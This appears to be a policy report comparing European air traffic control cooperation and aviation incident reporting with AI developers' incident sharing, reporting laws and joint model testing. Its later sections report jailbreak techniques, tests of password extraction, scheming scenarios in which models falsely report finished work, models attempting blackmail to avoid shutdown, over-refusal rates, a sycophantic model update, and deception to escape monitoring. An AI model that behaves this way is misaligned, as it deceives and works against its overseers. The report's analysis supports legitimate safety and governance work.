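Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft approached each other at the same altitude near the town of Überlingen. The controller in Zurich noticed less than a minute before they would have collided and told the Russian crew to descend. Collision-avoidance equipment on the two aircraft then instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the equipment, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft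 died, most of them children.

The controller was working at two desks while his only colleague on the night shift rested, a practice Skyguide's managers tolerated. Maintenance had also disabled the main telephone system and a visual warning that might have alerted him earlier. German controllers at Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and the Russian crew's descent against the advice of their collision-avoidance system. They also criticised Skyguide's management and unclear international rules on using the system. Understaffing and badly planned maintenance could also have caused an accident at a purely national centre, so Überlingen is not good evidence that cross-border control is dangerous.

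The border mattered more when Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany. In July 2006 the regional court in Konstanz ruled that air traffic control was a task of the German state, and that Germany had never validly transferred it to the Swiss company Skyguide. Germany's constitution at the time required federal administration of air traffic, and working arrangements between the German and Swiss providers could not replace a treaty. The court therefore held Germany liable for Skyguide's mistakes.

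Germany appealed, but the two sides settled in 2013 before the higher court ruled, so the judgment is not a firm precedent. Germany had already dealt with the constitutional problem in 2009 by amending its constitution to let foreign providers control its airspace if they were authorised under European law.

Responsibility was divided in practice. The airline sued the German state, and a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent manslaughter in 2007. Germany had let a foreign company control some of its air traffic for years without settling the legal basis for this, and then had to answer for staff it did not employ or supervise.

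A joint testing laboratory for AI models could lead to a similar dispute. If the laboratory missed a dangerous ability, the developer might blame it, and it might reply that the developer had chosen to release the model. The Konstanz ruling depended on a constitutional rule about state functions, so it does not show how a court would treat private companies. But it is a good reason for developers to agree on liability before they rely on each other's tests.

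### Alliances that providers chose

National providers have also formed alliances of their own. These grew around practical projects, and members could choose partners far from their own borders.

- **COOPANS** brings together the providers of Austria, Croatia, Denmark, Ireland, Portugal and Sweden. They develop and upgrade a common air traffic control system with one supplier, Thales.
- **iTEC** does similar work with another supplier, Indra. Spain, Germany and Britain started it, and the Netherlands, Norway, Lithuania and Poland were among those that joined later.
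- **Borealis** links nine providers in northern Europe, from Ireland and Iceland to Finland and Latvia. Its main project is free route airspace across their borders.

The two technology alliances deal with one of the largest costs of fragmentation, the separate development of equipment. A provider in COOPANS shares the cost of developing software with five others, but it has to agree with them on what the next version should do, so it gives up some freedom to order its own features. It still employs its own controllers and runs its own centres, and its charges do not depend on its partners' costs.

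The six members of COOPANS belong to four different functional airspace blocks. Ireland and Croatia have little reason to redesign their airspace together, but they can use the same software. Borealis, by contrast, depends on geography. It includes every member of the Danish–Swedish, UK–Ireland and North European blocks, plus Iceland. Its providers voluntarily built a larger region covering all three blocks.

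The alliances have clear limits. Europe still has several families of control systems, and members of the same alliance may install new equipment years apart. NATS began using an iTEC system at its Prestwick centre in 2016, whereas the Dutch provider was still preparing to replace its old system in the early 2020s. The savings are also difficult to measure, because nobody knows what each provider would have paid alone.

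### SESAR and the value of a deadline

Some technologies bring their full benefit only when almost everyone uses them. A control centre, for example, gains little from a new way of exchanging flight data if its neighbours cannot receive the data. Voluntary alliances often cannot solve this problem, and SESAR, the EU's air traffic management research programme, tries to.

Suppose ten providers can each buy a system for €10 million, and each will gain €15 million once all ten have it. Each would then be €5 million better off. But a provider that buys early has to wait for the others to buy before it sees the gain, so each would prefer to buy last. A legal deadline can solve this problem without a subsidy, because every provider benefits from buying as long as the others do too.

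The EU set up a public–private partnership for SESAR's research in 2007 and another body in 2014 to coordinate putting the results into use. As well as providing funding, it passed laws known as common projects, which require providers, airports and others to introduce particular technologies by fixed dates. The current one, Common Project 1, dates from 2021 and includes a deadline of the end of 2025 for free route airspace that crosses national borders.

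A common project binds states and providers more tightly than an alliance does, but only on specific technical changes. A provider keeps its control centres, can choose its own supplier, and knows in advance what it has to install, whereas the duty to form functional airspace blocks was vague.

In 2019 the European Court of Auditors examined how the EU had introduced SESAR's technology. It found that regulation and coordination had helped, partly by reducing the advantage of investing last, according to Science|Business. It was much more critical of the funding, concluding that most of the funded projects would have gone ahead without EU support. The EU had committed €3.8 billion to SESAR for 2005–2020, about two-thirds of it for deployment.

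We would expect this from the example of the ten providers. A subsidy can change the decision of a provider whose costs exceed its own benefits, such as the Spanish provider in the model by Adler and colleagues, but it is wasted on one that would invest anyway once it knew that the others would. The EU could have spent less by concentrating its money on providers that needed it, and the auditors criticised it for setting too few priorities.

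The auditors also found a conflict of interest, although they saw no deliberate wrongdoing. An alliance of airlines, airports and national providers managed the technology's deployment. Its members helped to screen applications for funding, including their own and those of competitors outside the alliance. Nicolas Warinsko, the alliance's general manager, denied any conflict, saying that the screening only produced suggestions and that an EU agency evaluated the applications.

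The industry and Eurocontrol renewed their deployment partnership in October 2025. They said it had mobilised €3 billion of investment in more than 350 projects and enabled €17 billion of savings, according to a statement from the Swedish national provider (LFV, *Renewed commitment to the modernisation and digitalisation of European air navigation services*, 2025). The partners have an interest in continued funding. If many of the projects would have happened anyway, as the auditors found for the earlier period, only part of those savings came from the programme.

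### The services compared

Several of these services constrain airlines, or the choice of technology, more than they constrain governments. The levels of authority in the table are those that states and their providers accepted.

| Service | Level of authority | Who pays | Right to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Common service, with take-off times that bind airlines and airport controllers | Airlines, mainly through route charges | None for EU members while the law applies | Works across 44 states; Eurocontrol estimates 3.1 million minutes of delay avoided in May–August 2026 |
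| Route charge collection | Common service | Airlines | Yes, by giving notice under the treaties | One monthly bill; each state keeps its own rate and income |
| Maastricht centre | Common service for separating aircraft | The four states, which recover the cost from airlines | Through the treaties, but a state would need another centre to take over | Low delays, which more than halved in summer 2026; no other group of states has copied it |
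| Swiss control over southern Germany | Common service, without a valid legal basis in 2002 according to the Konstanz court | Mainly airlines and Switzerland | Germany could take the airspace back | Continued after 2002; a court held Germany liable for Swiss mistakes |
| COOPANS and iTEC | Common methods and shared purchasing | Member providers, which recover the cost from airlines | Yes, subject to contracts | Shared systems, but several families of technology remain |
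| Borealis | Common methods | Member providers, with some EU funding | Yes | Free route airspace across much of northern Europe, introduced in stages |
| SESAR research | Exchange of information and joint development | The EU, Eurocontrol and industry | Yes, subject to contracts | New technology, with benefits that depend on its adoption |
| SESAR common projects | Binding decision on technology and deadlines | Providers, airports and airlines, with EU subsidies | None for EU members while the law applies | Auditors found that the rules helped and that most funded projects did not need the money |

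## Sharing incident reports in aviation and among AI developers

European governments kept their own air traffic control centres, but they pool occurrence reports, which describe aviation events that endangered, or could have endangered, an aircraft or people. By the end of 2019, the EU's central database held more than 2.5 million of these reports, and the aviation authorities of every member state could read them. This pooling is European aviation's closest equivalent to incident sharing among AI developers.

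### From the control room to the European database

The present system rests on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015. Suppose a controller in Hungary lets two airliners fly closer together than the rules allow. The crews turn away in time and land safely. The event still counts as an occurrence, because it could have ended in a collision, and several people now have deadlines to meet:

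1. **The people involved report the event.** The controller and both captains have 72 hours to report it, normally to their employers. The law places this duty on them personally. It places the same duty on people who design, maintain or load aircraft, repair navigation equipment or manage safety at airports.
2. **The employer tells an authority.** The Hungarian provider has 72 hours from learning of the event to send the details to the national authority. Organisations that hold a certificate from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, report to EASA instead.
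3. **The employer looks for the cause.** If it finds a safety risk, it has 30 days from the controller's report to send its first results and any planned remedy. It should normally finish the analysis within three months.
4. **The authority records the report and follows it up.** It stores the report without anyone's name, checks how the employer has rated the risk and monitors the remedy. If the remedy is inadequate, the authority has to make sure that the provider does more.
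5. **The authority sends the report to the European Central Repository.** It has 30 days to do so after entering the report in its national database. Aviation authorities and accident investigators throughout the EU have full online access.

If one airline is Irish and the other German, their reports reach the repository through Ireland and Germany. Hungary can then read the pilots' accounts of what happened in its airspace, even though neither airline reports to a Hungarian authority.

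Governments have little freedom to vary these rules. EASA's official guidance, *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, says that a state may not even shorten the 72-hour deadline to 36 hours. It also says that the law does not apply to automatic sources, such as flight recordings and radar calculations. The system therefore depends on people being willing to describe what went wrong, including their own mistakes.

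### Just culture

A controller who expects punishment has a good reason not to report incidents. The law is meant to remove that reason through "just culture", in which employers and authorities do not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience. They still do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

In the Hungarian example, the provider may not penalise the controller because of the report, and nobody may use it as evidence against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The state should also not prosecute an unintentional breach that it learned about only through the report, unless its criminal law requires otherwise. The same protection covers anyone else the report mentions.

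People lose the protection if they commit wilful misconduct or seriously disregard an obvious risk. According to the law's recitals, a person who deliberately fails to report an event and is then mentioned in a colleague's report should also lose protection and face penalties. This gives the controller a further reason to report, because the captains will probably do so anyway.

The protection has gaps. Victims can still sue, and national criminal law takes precedence, so a country can still bring prosecutions like those that followed the Überlingen collision. Removing names does not always hide people's identities either, because colleagues in a small organisation can often work out who was on duty.

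Governments also neglected the parts of the law that affected their own courts and ministries. Each state had to designate a body to enforce just culture. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) identified 11 that had not, and the Commission opened infringement cases against them. States also had to arrange with their judicial authorities how courts could use safety reports, but only seven had any such arrangement, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). At an industry workshop for that evaluation, only 4 of 31 participants knew that their country had a just culture body.

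### What authorities do with the reports

EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) counts 35 reports for every 1,000 airport movements in 2024, up from 15 in 2016. The repository received about 690,000 reports in 2023 and 2024 together, or nearly 950 a day. The accident rate fell in the first years of the new law, so reporting probably rose because staff and organisations reported a larger share of events, not because flying became more dangerous.

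The increase has been uneven across aviation. Airlines and other aircraft operators filed almost twice as many reports in 2024 as in 2019, and airports filed more than twice as many. Air traffic control providers filed 4 per cent fewer, a smaller fall than the 9 per cent drop in traffic over the same period. But the number of reports they filed fell in both 2023 and 2024 while traffic was growing, and EASA does not explain why.

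Analysts from the national authorities, EASA and the Commission study the pooled reports together. They look for risks that a single country might miss, for example because it has seen only two or three similar events. Their findings go into EASA's annual safety reviews and the European Plan for Aviation Safety, which sets out safety work for regulators and industry.

Collecting reports has proved easier than analysing them. Since January 2023, authorities have had to rate the risk of each occurrence on a common scale so that they can deal with the most serious first. EASA found that only 46 per cent of the records from 2023 and 2024 had a score. Authorities had left the field blank in 41 per cent and marked the score as pending in 13 per cent. Almost all the pending scores came from one country, which EASA does not name. National authorities had already told the Commission that the detailed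 rules on collecting and storing reports left them little time for analysis.

Providers and their staff get some useful information back. Providers must tell their staff what they have changed in response to reports, and each state publishes an annual safety review. A provider can also request data from the repository, but it normally receives details only about its own operations and equipment. Without a detailed written justification, it gets other organisations' data only in aggregated or anonymised form, and it may not pass the data on without consent.

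Industry made little use of this right. By the end of 2019 the authorities had received 86 requests and refused six of them. At the Commission's workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they reached the authorities. Fewer than half had taken preventive or corrective action based on their analyses, although almost all had used them for other purposes such as training. These small samples suggest that the European system serves regulators better than the people who supply the reports.

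It is also unclear how many accidents the law has prevented, and the evidence that it saved lives is much weaker than the evidence that it increased reporting. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the law took effect, but it had been falling since 2014, before the law applied, and other safety measures were changing at the same time. The European Commission concluded that the law had probably helped, but could not separate its effect from theirs.

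### The American alternative

In Europe, the controller's report goes first to an employer and then to a regulator. Staff can instead report directly to the authorities, but those authorities oversee the same industry. The United States has offered another route since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can send voluntary reports to NASA, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

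The reports go to NASA, which has no power to suspend a licence or fine an airline. The FAA has that power, but it generally does not use the reports against the people who send them. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported the incident to NASA within ten days. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

An analyst at NASA reads each report and removes anything that could identify the sender, according to the programme's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. The programme receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. If a report points to a wider hazard, NASA alerts the organisations that can deal with it. It also publishes the reports in an online database that researchers, companies and government agencies use.

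The American reports are easier to learn from than the European ones because anyone in aviation can read about other people's incidents. But NASA removes the names, so readers cannot check whether a particular airline corrected the fault. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often something happens, because people choose what to report. The European system is better suited to following up known problems, while NASA's is better suited to finding problems that staff might hide from an employer. American aviation also has separate mandatory reporting, so NASA's system does not have to do both jobs.

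### Why governments agreed to pool reports

The EU adopted the occurrence reporting law in April 2014, less than 16 months after the Commission proposed it in December 2012. It did not adopt the Commission's 2013 proposal to reform the Single European Sky until 2024. Both needed the agreement of member states and the Parliament, so the difference in speed probably came from what governments had to give up under each law.

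A state gives up very little by sharing a report. Its control centres stay open, its controllers keep their jobs and its income from route charges does not change. Its own authority still receives the report first and supervises the remedy. The state also benefits from other states' reports, because aircraft registered abroad use its airspace and an aircraft fault that appears in one country may soon appear in another. Almost every state therefore gains from sharing, so the participation condition holds for them without transfers from other states.

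A 2003 directive had already required states to collect occurrence reports and share them with each other, but the results were disappointing. Some governments held back data because they feared that others would use it to compare countries' safety records, including for marketing. The rules also removed so much detail from the shared reports that EASA and national authorities could not see crucial facts.

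The 2014 law solved both problems by controlling who could read the reports and how they could use them. It gave authorities full access and industry limited access, and nobody may use the information to assign blame or for any purpose other than safety. Under the recitals, states should also not use the exchange to set benchmarks for safety performance. Governments accepted both the exchange and the performance scheme, which depends on comparing providers, but they kept the safety reports out of those comparisons.

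AI developers have a similar reason to be cautious about sharing incident reports. A company that reports many attempts to misuse its models may have worse safeguards than its rivals, or it may be better at detecting misuse. If customers or journalists rank companies by the number of reports, the company that searches most thoroughly for misuse may appear the least safe.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

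Suppose an AI developer discovers that a criminal group has got past its model's safeguards and is using the model to plan attacks on hospital computers. The developer closes the accounts before any attack succeeds. This is the equivalent of the near miss over Hungary, and other developers would benefit from a warning.

If the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, it has a channel for that warning. All the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

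- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. A member might share signs that reveal a particular group of attackers.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon.

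The company could therefore send the jailbreak and what it knows about the attackers to the other members. They may use the information only for safety and security, for example to block the same prompt, test their own models or train them to refuse.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information their agreement covered, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests in biology and cybersecurity that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

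Outsiders cannot check how well this works. The Forum did not say how many reports members had exchanged, which companies had contributed, how quickly warnings had arrived or which faults anyone had fixed, so one company might have supplied almost everything. The Forum's examples also leave out the most sensitive case, in which a company tells its rivals about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Sharing a jailbreak does a company little harm and helps every recipient, whereas news of a new ability could reveal how far ahead the company is. Members may well share jailbreaks more readily, but no public figures confirm this.

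The Forum has reasons to keep its reports secret, since attackers would want to read them too. But it could publish totals by category and the typical time between discovery and warning without describing any jailbreaks, and that would still be far less than EASA publishes.

The Forum's six members in May 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Elon Musk's company xAI was not a member, nor were Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A review in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with the industry. The Forum has said it intends to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other developers of advanced models. Until it does, a warning about the hospital attacks may not reach a non-member whose model the criminals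 try next.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that people often confuse sharing, reporting and response. Sharing means that companies and others regularly swap safety knowledge, often before anything has gone wrong. Reporting means that a company formally notifies an authority about an event that meets certain criteria. Response means stopping an incident and repairing the damage.

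The distinction is useful because a company can do one without the others. When OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, it withdrew the update worldwide. That response did not depend on a duty to report. Conversely, an authority might receive a report of a serious attack and have nobody able to help. Aviation also separates response from reporting. Controllers and pilots deal with the emergency, and the occurrence report comes afterwards.

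The Forum only organises sharing. In slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST that month, it said it plays no part in mandatory reporting. It also warned that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange can expose them to legal reporting duties.

The Forum's concern is reasonable, although its members would also benefit from narrow duties. The European experience suggests that mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist. Airlines and providers must have channels for both, and most national authorities store the two kinds of report together without distinguishing them. Reporting still grew rapidly. But aviation law limits how reports can be used, and this may matter more than whether they were voluntary. An AI law without such protection could have the effect the Forum fears.

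### When the law requires an AI developer to report

The EU, California and New York have each passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice that adds detail | Senate Bill 53 | RAISE Act |
| Main trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property, the environment or basic rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious security breaches | Specified events involving injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Lawmakers followed California's framework closely |
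| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
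| In force | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The EU's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company that has signed the code follows its first report with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This resembles aviation's quick first report and later analysis, and it partly addresses the Forum's concern that short deadlines force companies to explain an incident before they understand it.

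Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act binds them either way. Meta, a member of the Forum, declined to sign the code in 2025, while xAI, which is not a member, signed the chapter on safety and security. The two companies could therefore report the same kind of incident through different channels.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a company that had signed the European code would have to report the breach within five days, while California would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury.

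The blocked attack on the hospitals would probably trigger none of these laws, because the company stopped it before it did any harm. California's rule on deceptive models, however, applies even if nobody has been hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. This is the closest American law comes to aviation's duty to report a near miss.

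Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to remove illegal content, correct their models where necessary and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these rules do not deal directly with catastrophic incidents. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it also has a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about certain kinds of risk.

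### The two systems compared

The near miss over Hungary and the blocked attack on the hospitals would take very different paths.

| Stage | European aviation | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Any event that endangered people or could have done so, with a common classification | Three broad categories in the Forum; separate legal definitions in each jurisdiction |
| Trigger | Mandatory for listed events, including near misses; voluntary for others | Mandatory mainly after serious harm; voluntary for most near misses |
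| Person responsible | The individual who was involved, then the employer | The company |
| Protection | Limits on punishment and on using reports to assign blame | Contractual limits on use in the Forum; protection for whistleblowers in some laws |
| Pooling | One repository for all EU authorities | A private exchange among Forum members; separate files at each authority |
| Feedback | Annual reviews, European safety plans and limited access to data | Private warnings among members; occasional public reports by companies |

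The most important gap is that AI developers have no duty to report near misses. In 2024, European aviation had three fatal airline accidents, but authorities received more than 300,000 occurrence reports. The accidents alone would have given them very little to learn from. AI regulators will mainly hear about events that have already caused serious harm, which will hopefully be rare.

AI developers could report near misses through the Forum, but its members decide what to send. An aviation regulator may learn of the same event from a pilot, a controller and an airline, so it can notice if one of them didn't report it. An AI company often holds the only records of an incident. An employee who disagrees with the company's decision about what to report can become a whistleblower, and California protects some employees who do. But whistleblowing is a more drastic step than filing a report that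 the law requires from everyone.

AI also has no central place where someone can connect incident reports. A jailbreak that succeeded against one developer in March and another in June might look like two isolated incidents to the authorities in Brussels and Sacramento. No law requires the European, Californian and New York authorities to maintain a shared database. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries, which may help but will arrive too late to warn anyone about a jailbreak.

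AI regulators also cannot calculate a rate comparable to 35 reports per 1,000 airport movements. They could divide incidents by conversations, users or hours of work by AI agents, but each would give a different result. Without an agreed measure, a rise in reports could mean more danger, more use of AI or better detection.

### Where aviation's model fits badly

Most aviation incidents involve mistakes, faulty equipment or bad weather, whereas many AI incidents involve people who intend harm and change their methods when a defence succeeds. A NASA newsletter about a confusing runway sign makes pilots more careful, but one explaining how criminals got past a model's safeguards would teach other criminals to do the same.

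This is a reason not to publish AI incidents in full, as NASA does with its anonymised reports, but it is not a reason to stop collecting them. European aviation also handles some reports about security, and the law denies industry direct access to the repository for security reasons. An AI authority could similarly give the full jailbreak to the developers that need to fix it and publish only the number and type of incidents. Cybersecurity researchers already do something similar when they report a flaw to a software company and wait until it is fixed before describing it publicly.

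Reports would be harder to anonymize than in aviation. An anonymous report from one of hundreds of airlines reveals little about its source. The Forum has six members, and a report that describes how a model behaves may let the other five identify the developer. The members are also competitors, whereas the full European repository is open only to public authorities and investigators. An independent body could remove commercial details before passing a warning on, as NASA's analysts remove personal ones, but its staff would need to understand the models well enough to keep the useful details. The companies would also have to comply with competition law when sharing reports.

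Just culture protects a controller who makes an honest mistake under pressure. An engineer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards deserves similar protection, and would probably report the mistake sooner with it. But a company that releases a model despite a known danger has made a business decision. The European law does not excuse providers from fixing the problems they report. An AI law could likewise protect individual staff without giving companies general immunity.

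AI developers may also need to share reports faster than aviation authorities do. A national authority may take 30 days to send an occurrence report to the European repository, which is acceptable for finding trends, but a jailbreak can spread online within hours. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user almost at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas fixing a fault in an aircraft type may require work on hundreds of planes. AI developers could therefore benefit from a fast warning even more than airlines do. This does not apply to models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot withdraw or repair copies people already have.

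## What AI developers share and keep in joint model testing

A developer knows what an incident report will disclose before sharing it, but cannot be sure what other participants will find in a joint evaluation. AI developers have let rivals test models already on the market and have given government testers access to some unreleased ones. They still decide themselves when a model is ready for release, although the European Commission can now intervene afterwards.

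### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Newer models have long since overtaken all six, so the scores are out of date, but the terms of the exchange are still a good guide to what close rivals will share.

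OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models through the public interface that any software developer can pay to use. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters that stop a dangerous request before the model answers it. Neither had to hand over its weights or an unreleased model. Apart from the relaxed safeguards, each company gave the other little that a paying customer could not get. Letting a competitor publish the results was probably a larger concession than giving it this access.

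OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** OpenAI put a password in a model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all achieved perfect scores on the easier of two versions.
- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or asking how people did something "in the past". The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini resisted most attempts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more often.
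- **Invented facts.** Without access to the web, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions. OpenAI's models answered far more of them, and got more right and more wrong.
- **Scheming.** With the testing company Apollo Research, OpenAI had built 13 scenarios that tempted a model to break a rule and lie about it. In one, the model faced an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it had finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, and there was almost no difference between the two companies overall.

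Anthropic relied more on automated conversations, using agents based on Claude to play users and invent situations in thousands of simulated exchanges. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, in conversations of about 100 turns. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. o3 refused harmless requests in about 4 per cent of extreme cases, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

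All the models attempted blackmail in some scenarios where it was the obvious way to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later said that the company's blackmail exercise was meant to produce "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A scenario built for that purpose can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it is very little evidence of how often this would happen in an office.

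The exchange seems to have confirmed more known problems than it revealed new ones. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. But Anthropic had also tested behaviour that OpenAI's tests did not emphasise, such as whether a model would report its user's crimes to the authorities. Anthropic saw this variety of tests as the main reason to cooperate. "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone," it wrote, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

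### Why the scores were not comparable

Neither company aimed to rank the models, and OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. Each had designed its tests around its own models. OpenAI's testers had written many of the hostile conversations by probing OpenAI's models for weaknesses, then replayed them to Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 on one such test, but they might have done worse against attacks written for them.

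The interfaces also differed. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can give the models separate instructions, called a developer message, that take priority over what the user types. In a test where a model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answers, adding a developer message raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 out of 1 and o3's to above 0.98. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of the comparison. This treated both companies' models alike, but it ignored a protection that OpenAI's customers could use.

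Anthropic's testing tools did not fit OpenAI's recommended way of running its models, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Some tests required the tester to write the first words of the model's reply, which OpenAI's interface did not let outsiders do. Anthropic left out o3-pro because the testing tools did not support it well.

Automated scoring caused further errors. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked how to turn away elderly and disabled tenants without saying so. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told the landlord to apply them equally. OpenAI's automatic grader marked this as a failure because the model had not bluntly refused. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading mistakes caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on this test. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and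 score many results, which could have introduced its own bias.

In terms of the four levels of authority, the two companies had exchanged information but had not adopted common methods. OpenAI thought more standardised tools would make future rounds of testing easier, and saw standardisation as a job for independent evaluators such as the British and American government institutes.

Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test other models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. Anyone can now run the same kind of automated audit without first negotiating with a rival. Access to the models remained less secure, and Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study*, reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access over alleged misuse. A testing programme that depends on a competitor's goodwill can therefore end for reasons unrelated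 to testing.

### The talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

A permanent body would make cooperation more secure. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks when, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing.

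Three days later, OpenAI confirmed the talks but said little about their content. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. The companies tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has said how it would enforce those standards.

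Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, lists other open questions. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself. The US government already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group also had not decided who could join or which models would count as "frontier". It did not expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later.

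The three companies first wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Self-regulation was therefore their second choice, which makes it less likely that they designed the body mainly to keep regulators out.

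Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. If three developers decide which models need testing and who is qualified to test them, they will have a conflict of interest like that of SESAR's deployment alliance, even if they act in good faith.

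Auditors may also hesitate to fail a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google if they need a certificate from a body those companies run. The body could reduce this risk by appointing independent directors and giving auditors fixed terms, but reports of its plans do not mention such protections.

### What outside testers can see

Several organisations outside the AI developers already test models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of such institutes in November 2024. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Gray Swan is a security startup.

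| Tester | Who chooses what to test | Access | Who designs the tests | What the public sees | Does release depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The two companies | Public interface, with some safeguards relaxed | Each tester | Two reports | No, the models were already public |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | Can include unreleased models and models without safeguards | The institute | Selected results | Only if the developer decides to wait |
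| CAISI | CAISI, but it needs the developer's agreement for closed models | Can include unreleased models; full access to downloadable ones | CAISI | Selected results | Only if the developer decides to wait |
| International network | Member institutes | Mainly models that anyone can download | Members together | Findings on testing methods | No |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | METR and Anthropic | Internal company data | METR | A report with Anthropic's redactions | No, it assessed the pace of research |
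| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan | Does not require internal access | Gray Swan | Rates of cheating for each model | No |

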